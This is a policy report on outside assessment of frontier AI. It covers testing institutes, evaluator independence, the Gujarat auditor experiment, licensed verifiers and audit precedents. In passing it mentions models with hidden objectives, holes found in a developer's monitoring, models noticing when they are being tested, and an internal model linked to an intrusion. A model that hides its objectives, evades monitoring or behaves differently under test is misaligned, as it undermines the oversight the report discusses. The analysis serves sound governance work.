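AISI is the strongest public tester whose record outsiders can judge. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, but the count comes from the annual report of AISI's own department, and nobody knows how many AISI missed. They also report that it has recruited leading technical staff despite paying less than private companies. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use its free testing software, Inspect. Ten other countries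 have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

The United States is home to most of the leading developers, but its testing centre, CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Brundage and colleagues put the cost of an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more, so CAISSI's whole annual budget would pay for at most ten.

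The centre has also become less stable since the spring. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would also be the centre's acting head. In November, the centre still had no permanent leader.

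CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Scale made DualChem public. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will affect the findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

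In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

Few other countries have much capacity of this kind. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) rates how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Its writers, who mostly work at Chinese institutions, used public information to rate each country on 22 indicators in six areas, ranging from laws and institutions to technical evaluation, verification and emergency response. A country in the top two of five tiers on an indicator has what the writers call "relatively stable arrangements" for it.

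| Indicator | Share of the 24 countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Independent verification and continuing compliance reviews | More than 40% |
| Red-teaming, system-level evaluation and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter |
| Reducing risks and controlling how AI is deployed | About a fifth |

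Countries have found it easier to write standards than to build the teams that check compliance. Fewer than 40% of the 24 countries, or at most nine, have stable arrangements for red-teaming and safety audits. The assessment is only a rough guide, because it rates countries rather than assessors and may miss good work that a government keeps confidential. Its data stop at 31 August, before the White House interrupted AISI's access. It also isn't fully independent confirmation of SaferAI's study, because two of that study's researchers contributed to the report.

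Demand for private assessors will soon grow, because six companies have promised under the White House accord to hire an outside auditor or evaluator by 31 December. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, because nobody can properly audit work they don't understand. Most people with that expertise work for the developers, which can usually pay them more.

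### Consequences for bad assessments

An assessor that wrongly approves a frontier model has little to lose beyond its reputation. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and put auditing firms under direct government oversight. If the clearinghouse could revoke accreditation, careless work would be riskier for the firms. The clearinghouse is still only a proposal, and California has until May 2027 to decide how it will approve private assessors.

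Penalties also require a way to discover bad assessments, which usually come to light when something goes wrong or a second team repeats the work. Learning that something went wrong depends on incident reporting, for which only about a quarter of the 24 countries have stable arrangements. President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. That should help if companies comply, but an incident report will expose a bad assessment only if somebody compares the two.

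Secrecy makes the second route harder. Other researchers can't correct CAISSI's findings if the centre doesn't publish them. The Federation of American Scientists similarly complains that under the June executive order, no qualified outsider can catch the National Security Agency's errors. METR, by contrast, publishes its reasoning when it reviews a developer's claims, so others can criticise it for a bad judgement. Publication is an inexpensive substitute for formal penalties, but it has less effect on a firm that most customers have never heard of.

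### How the conditions compare

Business uses rate better on every condition, mainly because their failures are easier to see and repair. The judgements on catastrophic risk apply to claims that, for example, a frontier model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, or that its developer can keep it under control.

| Condition | Main evidence on frontier AI | Judgement for catastrophic risks | Judgement for business uses |
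|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed criteria | No standard defines a rigorous audit; the median safety framework scored 18%; the US threshold for cyber abilities is secret | Not met | Partly met; certifiers can use published standards, but those for agents are at an early stage |
| Valid methods | Tests can compare models and reveal dangerous abilities, but can't rule out hidden objectives | Partly met for abilities; not met for hidden objectives | Often met where companies soon learn the true outcomes |
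| Access | Two developers have promised evaluators employee-level access; AISI lost access to new models for 17 days | Partly met, but developers or governments can withdraw it | Partly met; a client can grant access by contract, but many worry about exposing their systems |
| Capacity | AISI has a strong record; CAISSI has $10 million a year and no permanent head; at most nine of 24 countries have stable arrangements for red-teaming and audits | Not met | Partly met; the UK has over 524 firms, but demand for outside checks is low |
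| Consequences for bad assessments | Frontier auditors have no dedicated accreditation to lose; few countries have stable incident reporting | Not met | Partly met where certifiers can lose their accreditation |

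## Whether the checkers can be independent

Independence, the sixth condition, depends on what an assessor stands to gain or lose from a finding, so even an honest assessor can lack it. In frontier AI, the developer usually chooses the assessor, sometimes pays for the work, and decides whether to invite the assessor back. The developer may also be the assessor's former or future employer.

### When the company chooses and pays

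Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years. If a critical report would raise the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, writing one costs the firm $2 million on average. A regulator could penalise lenient audits, but if it rechecked one audit in five and always spotted leniency, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million to make honesty more profitable. If somebody other than the developer chose the auditor and paid the fee, a critical report would cost the firm no future business, and a much smaller penalty would be enough.

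Letting a developer choose its assessor can distort the result even when every assessor is honest. Suppose three competent assessors each have a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent. If the developer asks all three for a preliminary opinion, there is a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) that at least one would pass the model. The developer can then hire that assessor and publish an honest but mistaken report.

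On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as the first evaluator to work inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but neither existed yet. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) also acknowledged that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

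The same day, twelve research organisations released the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It says that developers should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. The forum's members include evaluators that compete with Accenture for this work, but the Enron accounting scandal showed the value of such a rule. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services to the company. Enron collapsed the next year, and Congress then banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit.

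The letter does allow a developer to pay a fixed fee. The fee doesn't depend on the audit's findings, but the developer's decision to commission another audit might.

Some non-profits take no fees. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic estimating how much faster its models were improving. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

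Donations can create a weaker form of the same conflict. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that in 2025 the non-profit received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, as personal donations without conditions. It received nothing from the companies and had carried out no paid evaluations. But employees of an AI company often hold much of their wealth in its shares, so a finding that hurt Anthropic could leave some of Transluce's donors with less to give. Disclosure lets readers take this into account, but Transluce still depends on the money.

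### Where the assessors come from

Many of the people able to assess a frontier model have worked for a developer, and most of the others could get a job at one. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces the links between the forum's members and the industry. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators, while staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel about a similar arrangement in oil or tobacco.

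Bak-Coleman's argument is about whether the public could reasonably accept the evaluators as independent. He doesn't show that any of these ties changed a finding. His test, taken from METR's own policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would have materially less trust in the assessment.

In his second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations. He points out that its question about employment covers only jobs held with the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, not recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. One of the evaluators on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this,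 but could still truthfully answer "no" to the question about employment.

Ties to a competitor can bias an assessor too. In November, OpenAI announced that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, would assess it from the inside. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't rule out the arrangement. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

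METR also discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic could end METR's access, and a bank can't remove its supervisors.

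It seems too strong to say that the checkers can't be independent. METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and its red-teamer found holes in Anthropic's monitoring. But METR's November assessment shows how much still depends on the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say how much they relied on the redacted evidence. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but readers have to take METR's word for what that evidence showed.

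A waiting period is more practical than banning everyone who has worked for a developer, which would exclude much of the available expertise. Assessors could be required to wait two years before assessing a former employer, and about as long before joining a company they had assessed. They would probably want higher pay in return. On the scale used for the other five conditions, independence is partly met for claims about catastrophic risk. Some assessors refuse fees and publish unwelcome findings, but they do so under rules they wrote and enforce themselves.

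### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make auditors more independent comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required its potentially most polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, who visited several times a year to measure air and water pollution. The state regulated auditors' qualifications and how many plants each could audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

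The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and a sample of 473 plants. During 2009 and 2010, they changed the system for 233 randomly chosen plants and left it unchanged for the other 240.

| Feature | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned an auditor at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a fee it had negotiated | A central pool paid a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements |
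| Rechecking | Auditors had little reason to expect it | Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' |

The rechecks (called "back-checks" in the study) also covered some of the ordinary audits, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported with what plants emitted. Ordinary auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the rechecks found that 59% did.

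Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were more truthful at the plants that had not hired them. A few dishonest firms therefore can't explain the false reports.

The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall compared with how much pollution varied between plants. The worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, but it tended to reserve these penalties for extreme violations, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an accurate report.

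Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they couldn't tell exactly how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little if nobody had rechecked the readings. Two years is also too short to show whether plants and auditors would eventually have found new ways to collude. Gujarat found the results convincing enough to add random assignment to its rules in 2015.

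### What carries over to AI

The most useful result for AI is that the Gujarat auditors who worked under both systems gave different answers depending on who had hired them. This matters because developers and evaluators often respond to questions about independence by pointing to the integrity of the people involved.

Back-checks would be easy to adopt for some claims about AI. A second team could rerun a sample of the first team's tests, reread the same logs, or try to reach the internet from a machine that the first team had called isolated. The engineers in Gujarat could put an instrument in the same chimney, but no instrument measures the probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. Two honest teams might estimate it differently, and paying a team more for agreeing with the other could encourage both to report what they thought everyone else believed.

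Random assignment requires a pool of assessors who can do each other's work. If only three teams could audit a frontier developer, each would expect to return to the same companies every few audits, so it would have a reason to stay on good terms with them. The developer would also have to show its secrets to a team it had not chosen. A public body would need to vet the pool beforehand and let a developer object to an assessor with ties to a competitor.

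Paying assessors centrally wouldn't stop them from hoping for a job with the developer, which could be worth far more than the audit fee. An AI scheme would need a waiting period before assessors could work for a developer they had assessed, as well as the changes that worked in Gujarat. It would also need somebody with the power to act on the reports. The Gujarat plants answered to a regulator that could shut them down, whereas an auditor under the White House accord reports to the developer's board.

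### Credit ratings and the Boeing 737 MAX

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks that created mortgage securities paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. The agencies competed for this business, and a bank could ask several how they were likely to rate a security and hire the most favourable. Investors relied on the ratings but had no part in choosing the agency. According to the US government's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it gave that rating that year.

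Regulators had made the problem worse by writing ratings into their rules. Some investors could buy only highly rated securities, and banks could hold less capital against them. Issuers therefore needed a good rating whether or not anyone believed it. A law that rewards AI developers for having a certificate could create the same demand, unless somebody also checks the certificates.

Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX failed in a different way. The Federal Aviation Administration had authorised some Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf, while Boeing continued to pay and manage them. During development, Boeing increased the power of software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Key FAA officials did not know about the change. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after the sensor gave false readings, killing 346 people.

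The House transportation committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites a 2016 survey of Boeing employees authorised to do certification work for the FAA, in which 39% of those who responded perceived undue pressure. Delegation had left the FAA dependent on people whose careers Boeing controlled, and with too little knowledge of its own to notice what they left out. Embedded evaluators at AI companies are in a better position as long as another organisation employs them. But a government that relied on them entirely and kept no experts of its own would also know too little to notice what they left out.

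### Licensed verifiers

The most developed proposal for private checking is Ball's plan for licensed auditors. He has promoted it since early 2025, and Fathom, a group he is affiliated with, calls the auditors independent verification organisations, or IVOs. In Hyperdimensional, he suggests separate bodies for cyberattacks, biological risks and the use of AI to build better AI. Certification could be voluntary, and governments could encourage it by buying only from certified companies or giving them some protection from lawsuits. He expects that large businesses and insurers would also avoid uncertified developers.

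*Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) turns a version of this into a detailed legislative proposal. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, dated the discussion draft 2 June. Under it, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the IVOs.

| Question | Provision in the draft |
|---|---|
| Who needs an audit? | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if they and their affiliates had revenue above $500 million the year before |
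| How often? | Within a year of the law's enactment, then twice a year, with extra audits if the center's director orders them |
| Who chooses the IVO? | The developer "retains" one from those with a licence |
| Who pays? | The draft has no central fund for audits, so presumably the developer; the center would get $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees from IVOs and developers |
| What can the IVO see? | Unredacted records, staff and systems, subject to reasonable security limits |
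| Who sees the report? | The director and any state attorney general who opts in; the public gets periodic summaries of findings across audits |
| What can a developer lose? | Up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately |
| What can an IVO lose? | Its licence; the draft sets no fine for IVOs |

The draft is stronger than California's SB 53 in several ways. An IVO would assess both whether a developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer had followed it. If new information undermined an earlier conclusion, the IVO would have to tell the director within seven days. A developer that refused to hire an IVO for a year could owe $365 million, whereas SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

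The draft would give an IVO limited power to enforce its findings. It doesn't list refusing to follow an IVO's recommendations as a violation subject to fines, though the director's regulations might require corrective action. An IVO also couldn't block a release. If a developer's failure to comply posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO would have to refer the matter to the Attorney General within seven days, and the Attorney General could seek a court order.

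The draft includes safeguards against conflicts of interest, but leaves out the reforms tested in Gujarat. Licence applicants would have to demonstrate independence from the AI industry, and IVOs would have to report where their money came from. A developer could still choose the most lenient licensed firm. The director could order a further audit to reproduce or validate an earlier one, which resembles a back-check. But the developer would "obtain" that audit too, and the draft does not require the director to choose the auditor.

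Obernolte and Trahan also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had audited. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This would stop one lawsuit from destroying a small assessor, and might persuade more firms to enter the field. But an IVO that was merely careless would lose at most its licence. The director would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified failed to keep risks acceptable, so a lot would depend on how willing the director was to use that power.

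The draft's definition of acceptable risk is also a problem. It requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, so a private firm whose client wants a particular answer would be making a political judgement.

The audit requirement would expire three years after the law took effect unless Congress renewed it. Since the first audits might not begin for a year, regulators would have about two years of reports to judge whether the system worked. A short trial is sensible for an untested scheme, but firms may hesitate to hire and train staff for a market that could disappear so soon.

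### Who audits the auditors

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* lists what AI assurance lacks compared with older professions, including accreditation, clear liability and rules on independence. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients can't tell which assessors can do the work. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, said that people will always suspect a "pay-for-play business" of partiality, so auditors need someone above them to check that they follow the rules. Fathom campaigns for IVOs, and Brown and Sullivan work for firms that sell assurance, but the risk the two men describe applies to their own industry.

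Accreditation could stop a firm with no experience of frontier models from claiming to audit them. It would be less likely to catch a competent firm that was lenient with an important client, because somebody would have to recheck that particular audit.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, inspects a selection of American financial audits each year and can fine or bar auditors. Most of its money comes from a levy on listed companies, so it doesn't depend on the goodwill of the audit firms it inspects. Companies still pay their own auditors, but a committee of the company's board must choose them, rather than the managers whose accounts they examine.

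Even this body has had trouble with people changing jobs. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, hired staff from the oversight board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Its employees then re-reviewed some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An overseer of AI auditors would have to keep its choice of back-checks secret, for much the same reason that evaluators don't want a model to know when it is being tested.

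The small number of frontier assessors can also make them harder to discipline. If three firms could do the work and one performed badly, revoking its licence would remove a third of the country's capacity. An overseer might hesitate to do that, and the firms would know it. Training more assessors therefore makes the threat of revoking a licence more credible and shortens the queue for audits.

### Payment that doesn't depend on the company

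The simplest alternative to fees from the audited company is a levy. Developers would pay into a fund according to their size, and the fund's managers would choose and pay the assessors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit costs at least $1 million, so two audits a year for each of six developers would cost at least $12 million. Anthropic alone expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. The industry can afford the fund even if real audits cost several times the minimum.

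Developers could set up a pooled fund to pay evaluators without waiting for Congress. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) already says that evaluators should neither hold equity in the companies they evaluate nor depend on them financially, and paying evaluators through a pool would bring Anthropic closer to that standard. But a developer could leave a voluntary pool after a bad report. A legal duty to contribute would prevent this, provided the law also kept developers from controlling the fund.

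### Private firms or government

Ball's case for private assessors is mainly practical. They could pay far more than government salaries and buy computing power quickly. They could also experiment with new methods, such as continuous audits done partly by AI, which he doesn't expect from an agency bound by hiring and purchasing rules. He thinks foreign governments would more readily accept findings from a private body than from an American agency whose policies change with each president. That could spare American developers some duplicate audits abroad.

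The point about pay is sound but not decisive, since Britain's AISI has recruited leading experts on lower salaries. The point about foreign acceptance is weaker if the private body's licence depends on the same American government. Ball also had interests in the outcome. He had a tie to Fathom and was about to join OpenAI, which would have to hire auditors under such a law. He reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had expressed support for the broad idea.

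None of Ball's arguments depends on developers choosing their own auditors. If a public body assigned clients to private audit firms and a common fund paid the fees, developers would lose only their influence over who audits them. The firms could still pay well, work quickly and earn respect abroad.

Kristian Stout, a lawyer who writes about technology policy, doubts that licensed verifiers would replace much government. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) points out that verifiers need licences, access to secret systems, and the authority to demand information and withdraw certificates, all of which depend on the state. In his view, the scheme only reorganises state oversight around new intermediaries. Since developers would pay the verifiers, he expects the verifiers to face the same conflict of interest as credit-rating agencies.

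Stout published this in May 2026, in response to an earlier post by Ball. He is right that private verifiers need state power, and the June draft itself relies on federal licences, fines and court orders. But Ball doesn't propose that private audits work without the state, so this is not an objection to his proposal. The credit-rating comparison is a stronger objection to the draft, because the draft would let developers choose their verifiers. It would be much weaker against a version that assigned verifiers at random and paid them centrally.

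Stout would rather control access to the most dangerous capabilities, perhaps by having providers check who their customers are, as banks do. That could reduce misuse by customers, but it would have done nothing about the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, is more sympathetic to outside assessment. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise than internal reviews. CDT's companion article warns that a poorly designed system could miss the most important ways AI causes harm, or neglect the harms that affect people most. The June draft is open to this criticism because its audits cover only catastrophic risks. An IVO could give a developer a clean report while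 the developer's model was helping landlords discriminate against tenants. Companies might then use the report to deflect complaints about problems the IVO had never examined.

Government assessors avoid the conflict of interest that fees create, but they can face pressure from politicians and industry. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. The American testing centre now reports informally to the White House, which wants American AI companies to succeed. An official who depends on the president's approval may risk as much by writing a critical report as a private auditor who depends on the developer's approval.

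The skills and the powers don't have to belong to the same organization. A public body could license private teams, assign them at random and pay them from a levy, while government testers recheck a sample of their work. To limit political pressure, the law could give the head of that body a fixed term and require the body to publish its reasons when it rejects an assessor's findings. A foreign institute such as AISI could also repeat some of the tests. The White House has already shown that it can interrupt that kind of access, so this would need an agreement between the two governments that a president couldn't override with a request to two companies.

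## What happened when rules came before the means of checking

A law requiring every frontier developer to have an independent audit would probably take effect before there were enough good auditors. That might be a reason to wait, but the law might also create more auditors, since few firms will train staff for audits that nobody has to buy. Legislators have faced this choice in other fields, and five cases in which they imposed the duty early give some evidence of the results.

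### Company accounts in the United States

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which required companies that sold shares to the public to publish financial statements certified by an independent accountant. A second act in 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission, which later required audited annual reports from listed companies.

Accounting Today's opinion article *Building the architecture before the crash* points out that the acts created a legal duty to have accounts verified, a practice that already existed. New York had licensed public accountants since 1896, and the economist George Benston later found that accountants audited about four-fifths of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926. At the hearings on the 1933 bill, Congress considered having government auditors do the work. Arthur Carter, who led New York's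 society of accountants, argued for private firms. When a senator asked him who audited the accountants, he replied, "Our conscience." In the end, Congress gave the work to private firms.

The profession's standards were still incomplete. The standard forms of audit opinion took shape only after 1929, according to Accounting Today's *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked*. In 1938, investigators found that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets. The auditors had checked the paperwork for the stock in its warehouses but had not inspected the stock itself, because the profession's standards didn't require it. The profession changed those standards in 1939.

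Serious outside inspection came almost 70 years after the first act. Until then, the profession mostly disciplined itself, partly by having firms review each other. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen's audit practice a clean review within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy in December 2001. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board the next year.

The American duty therefore took hold quickly because auditors already existed, but their methods improved only after one fraud, and they got an independent inspector only after another. Accounting Today describes the usual sequence as failure, then mandate, then architecture. This fits the oversight board better than the audit firms, many of which were in business before the crash. The article urges accountants to start work on AI before a disaster forces them to, which would benefit both their business and the public.

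### Medical devices in the European Union

In the EU, a manufacturer can't sell a high-risk medical device, such as a pacemaker, until a notified body has certified it. A notified body is an assessor, usually a private firm, that a national government has approved. In 2010, French inspectors found that the company Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone, although a notified body had certified its quality system. The EU responded in 2017 with the Medical Device Regulation, which required better clinical evidence from manufacturers and more expertise from notified bodies.

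Every notified body had to apply for approval again, including those that had done the work for decades. More than 50 had been approved under the old rules, but only about 20 had been approved under the new rules when they took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. The new rules also required more work for each device.

According to the European Commission, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications by October 2022, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. About 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. A new certificate typically took 13 to 18 months to get, so a manufacturer that had not applied by early 2023 was unlikely to have one in time.

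In March 2023, the EU moved the deadline from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. Manufacturers got the extra time only if they applied to a notified body by May 2024 and their device posed no unacceptable risk. Hospitals might have run out of devices that doctors had used safely for years if the EU had kept the old deadline.

The number of notified bodies grew to 36 by early 2023 and about 50 by 2025, so the mandate did produce assessors, but only about eight years after the law passed. In the meantime, many patients relied on certificates issued under rules the EU had already decided were too weak.

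### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places duties on the makers of "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these systems are built for uses the act lists, such as screening job applicants, and others are parts of regulated products such as medical devices. Makers must manage the risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the system is accurate enough for its purpose. These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products.

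The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun. It cites late technical standards and countries' slowness in setting up their authorities and assessment arrangements. The Commission had originally asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025.

| Date | What happens | Original date |
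|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Notified bodies already approved for products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them, under certain conditions | None |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for the listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 |
| 27 January 2028 | The notified bodies' temporary permission ends, after 18 months | None |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

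The temporary permission ends about six months before the product duties begin. A notified body without full approval under the AI Act by then will have to stop assessing AI just when demand is likely to be rising. These bodies can apply for full approval at any time. Under the regulation, new ones can use a single application for both the AI Act and the product law where the product law has such a procedure.

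A shortage of assessors can explain only part of the delay. Among the listed uses, the act currently provides for notified bodies only for biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Makers of other systems assess themselves, but they need criteria as much as an outside assessor does. If a company followed official standards, it could presume that it complied with the law. Without such standards, it has to decide for itself what counts as accurate enough, and a regulator may later disagree.

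The Commission had first proposed that the duties begin once it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than the dates now in force. Legislators chose the fixed dates instead. Fixed dates let companies plan and prevent an endless wait, but the same problem will return if the standards are late again.

The delay will also have an effect after the duties begin in December 2027. If a type of system is lawfully on the market before then, a company can keep selling it without certification until it significantly changes the design. A company with a doubtful hiring tool therefore has a reason to launch it before the deadline and then leave the design alone.

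The postponement doesn't cover Article 55's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. For those duties, the EU has gone ahead with its code of practice instead of waiting for detailed standards.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to help choose people for jobs or promotions. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, it was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

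The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The city's rules also left much of the method open. Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors mostly had to decide for themselves how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

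To find out whether employers were complying, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students at Cornell University, who searched for audits in October and November 2023 as if they were looking for work. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list based mainly on where Cornell graduates had found jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers checked the students' findings and invited employers to correct mistakes.

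| Group | Employers | Audit reports found | Notices to applicants found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Had no jobs open there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The roughly 95% of employers without an audit report were not necessarily breaking the law. They might not use such a tool, or might still be looking for an auditor. They might also have decided that the law didn't apply, because it covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two companies could use the same software and only one of them need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", where outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many are breaking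 the law.

The reports that employers did publish were suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market fell short of the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This could be rational for the client. The city's fines could reach $547,500 a year in theory, but a published report showing bias could be evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

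For *Auditing the Audits*, a later and larger study that looked more closely at what the audits measured, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every report they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers had replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address, so nobody could compare the two without a saved copy of the old one.

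Gerchick and colleagues found that many audits lacked data on applicants' race or sex, which could conceal violations of the four-fifths rule. In the example above, if the tool had advanced 42 of the 100 women, the impact ratio would have been 0.84, which looks acceptable. But suppose the tool also rejected 40 applicants who hadn't given their sex. If all 40 were women, the true rate for women would be 42 out of 140, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. An auditor who left those 40 people out could calculate everything correctly and still mislead readers. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team has published its data and code for others to check.

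In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city had enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. The department relied mainly on complaints to find other violations, but when the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

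The 32 companies were also an odd group to check because they didn't include employers that had ignored the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the companies came from lists, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of companies that had already published audits.

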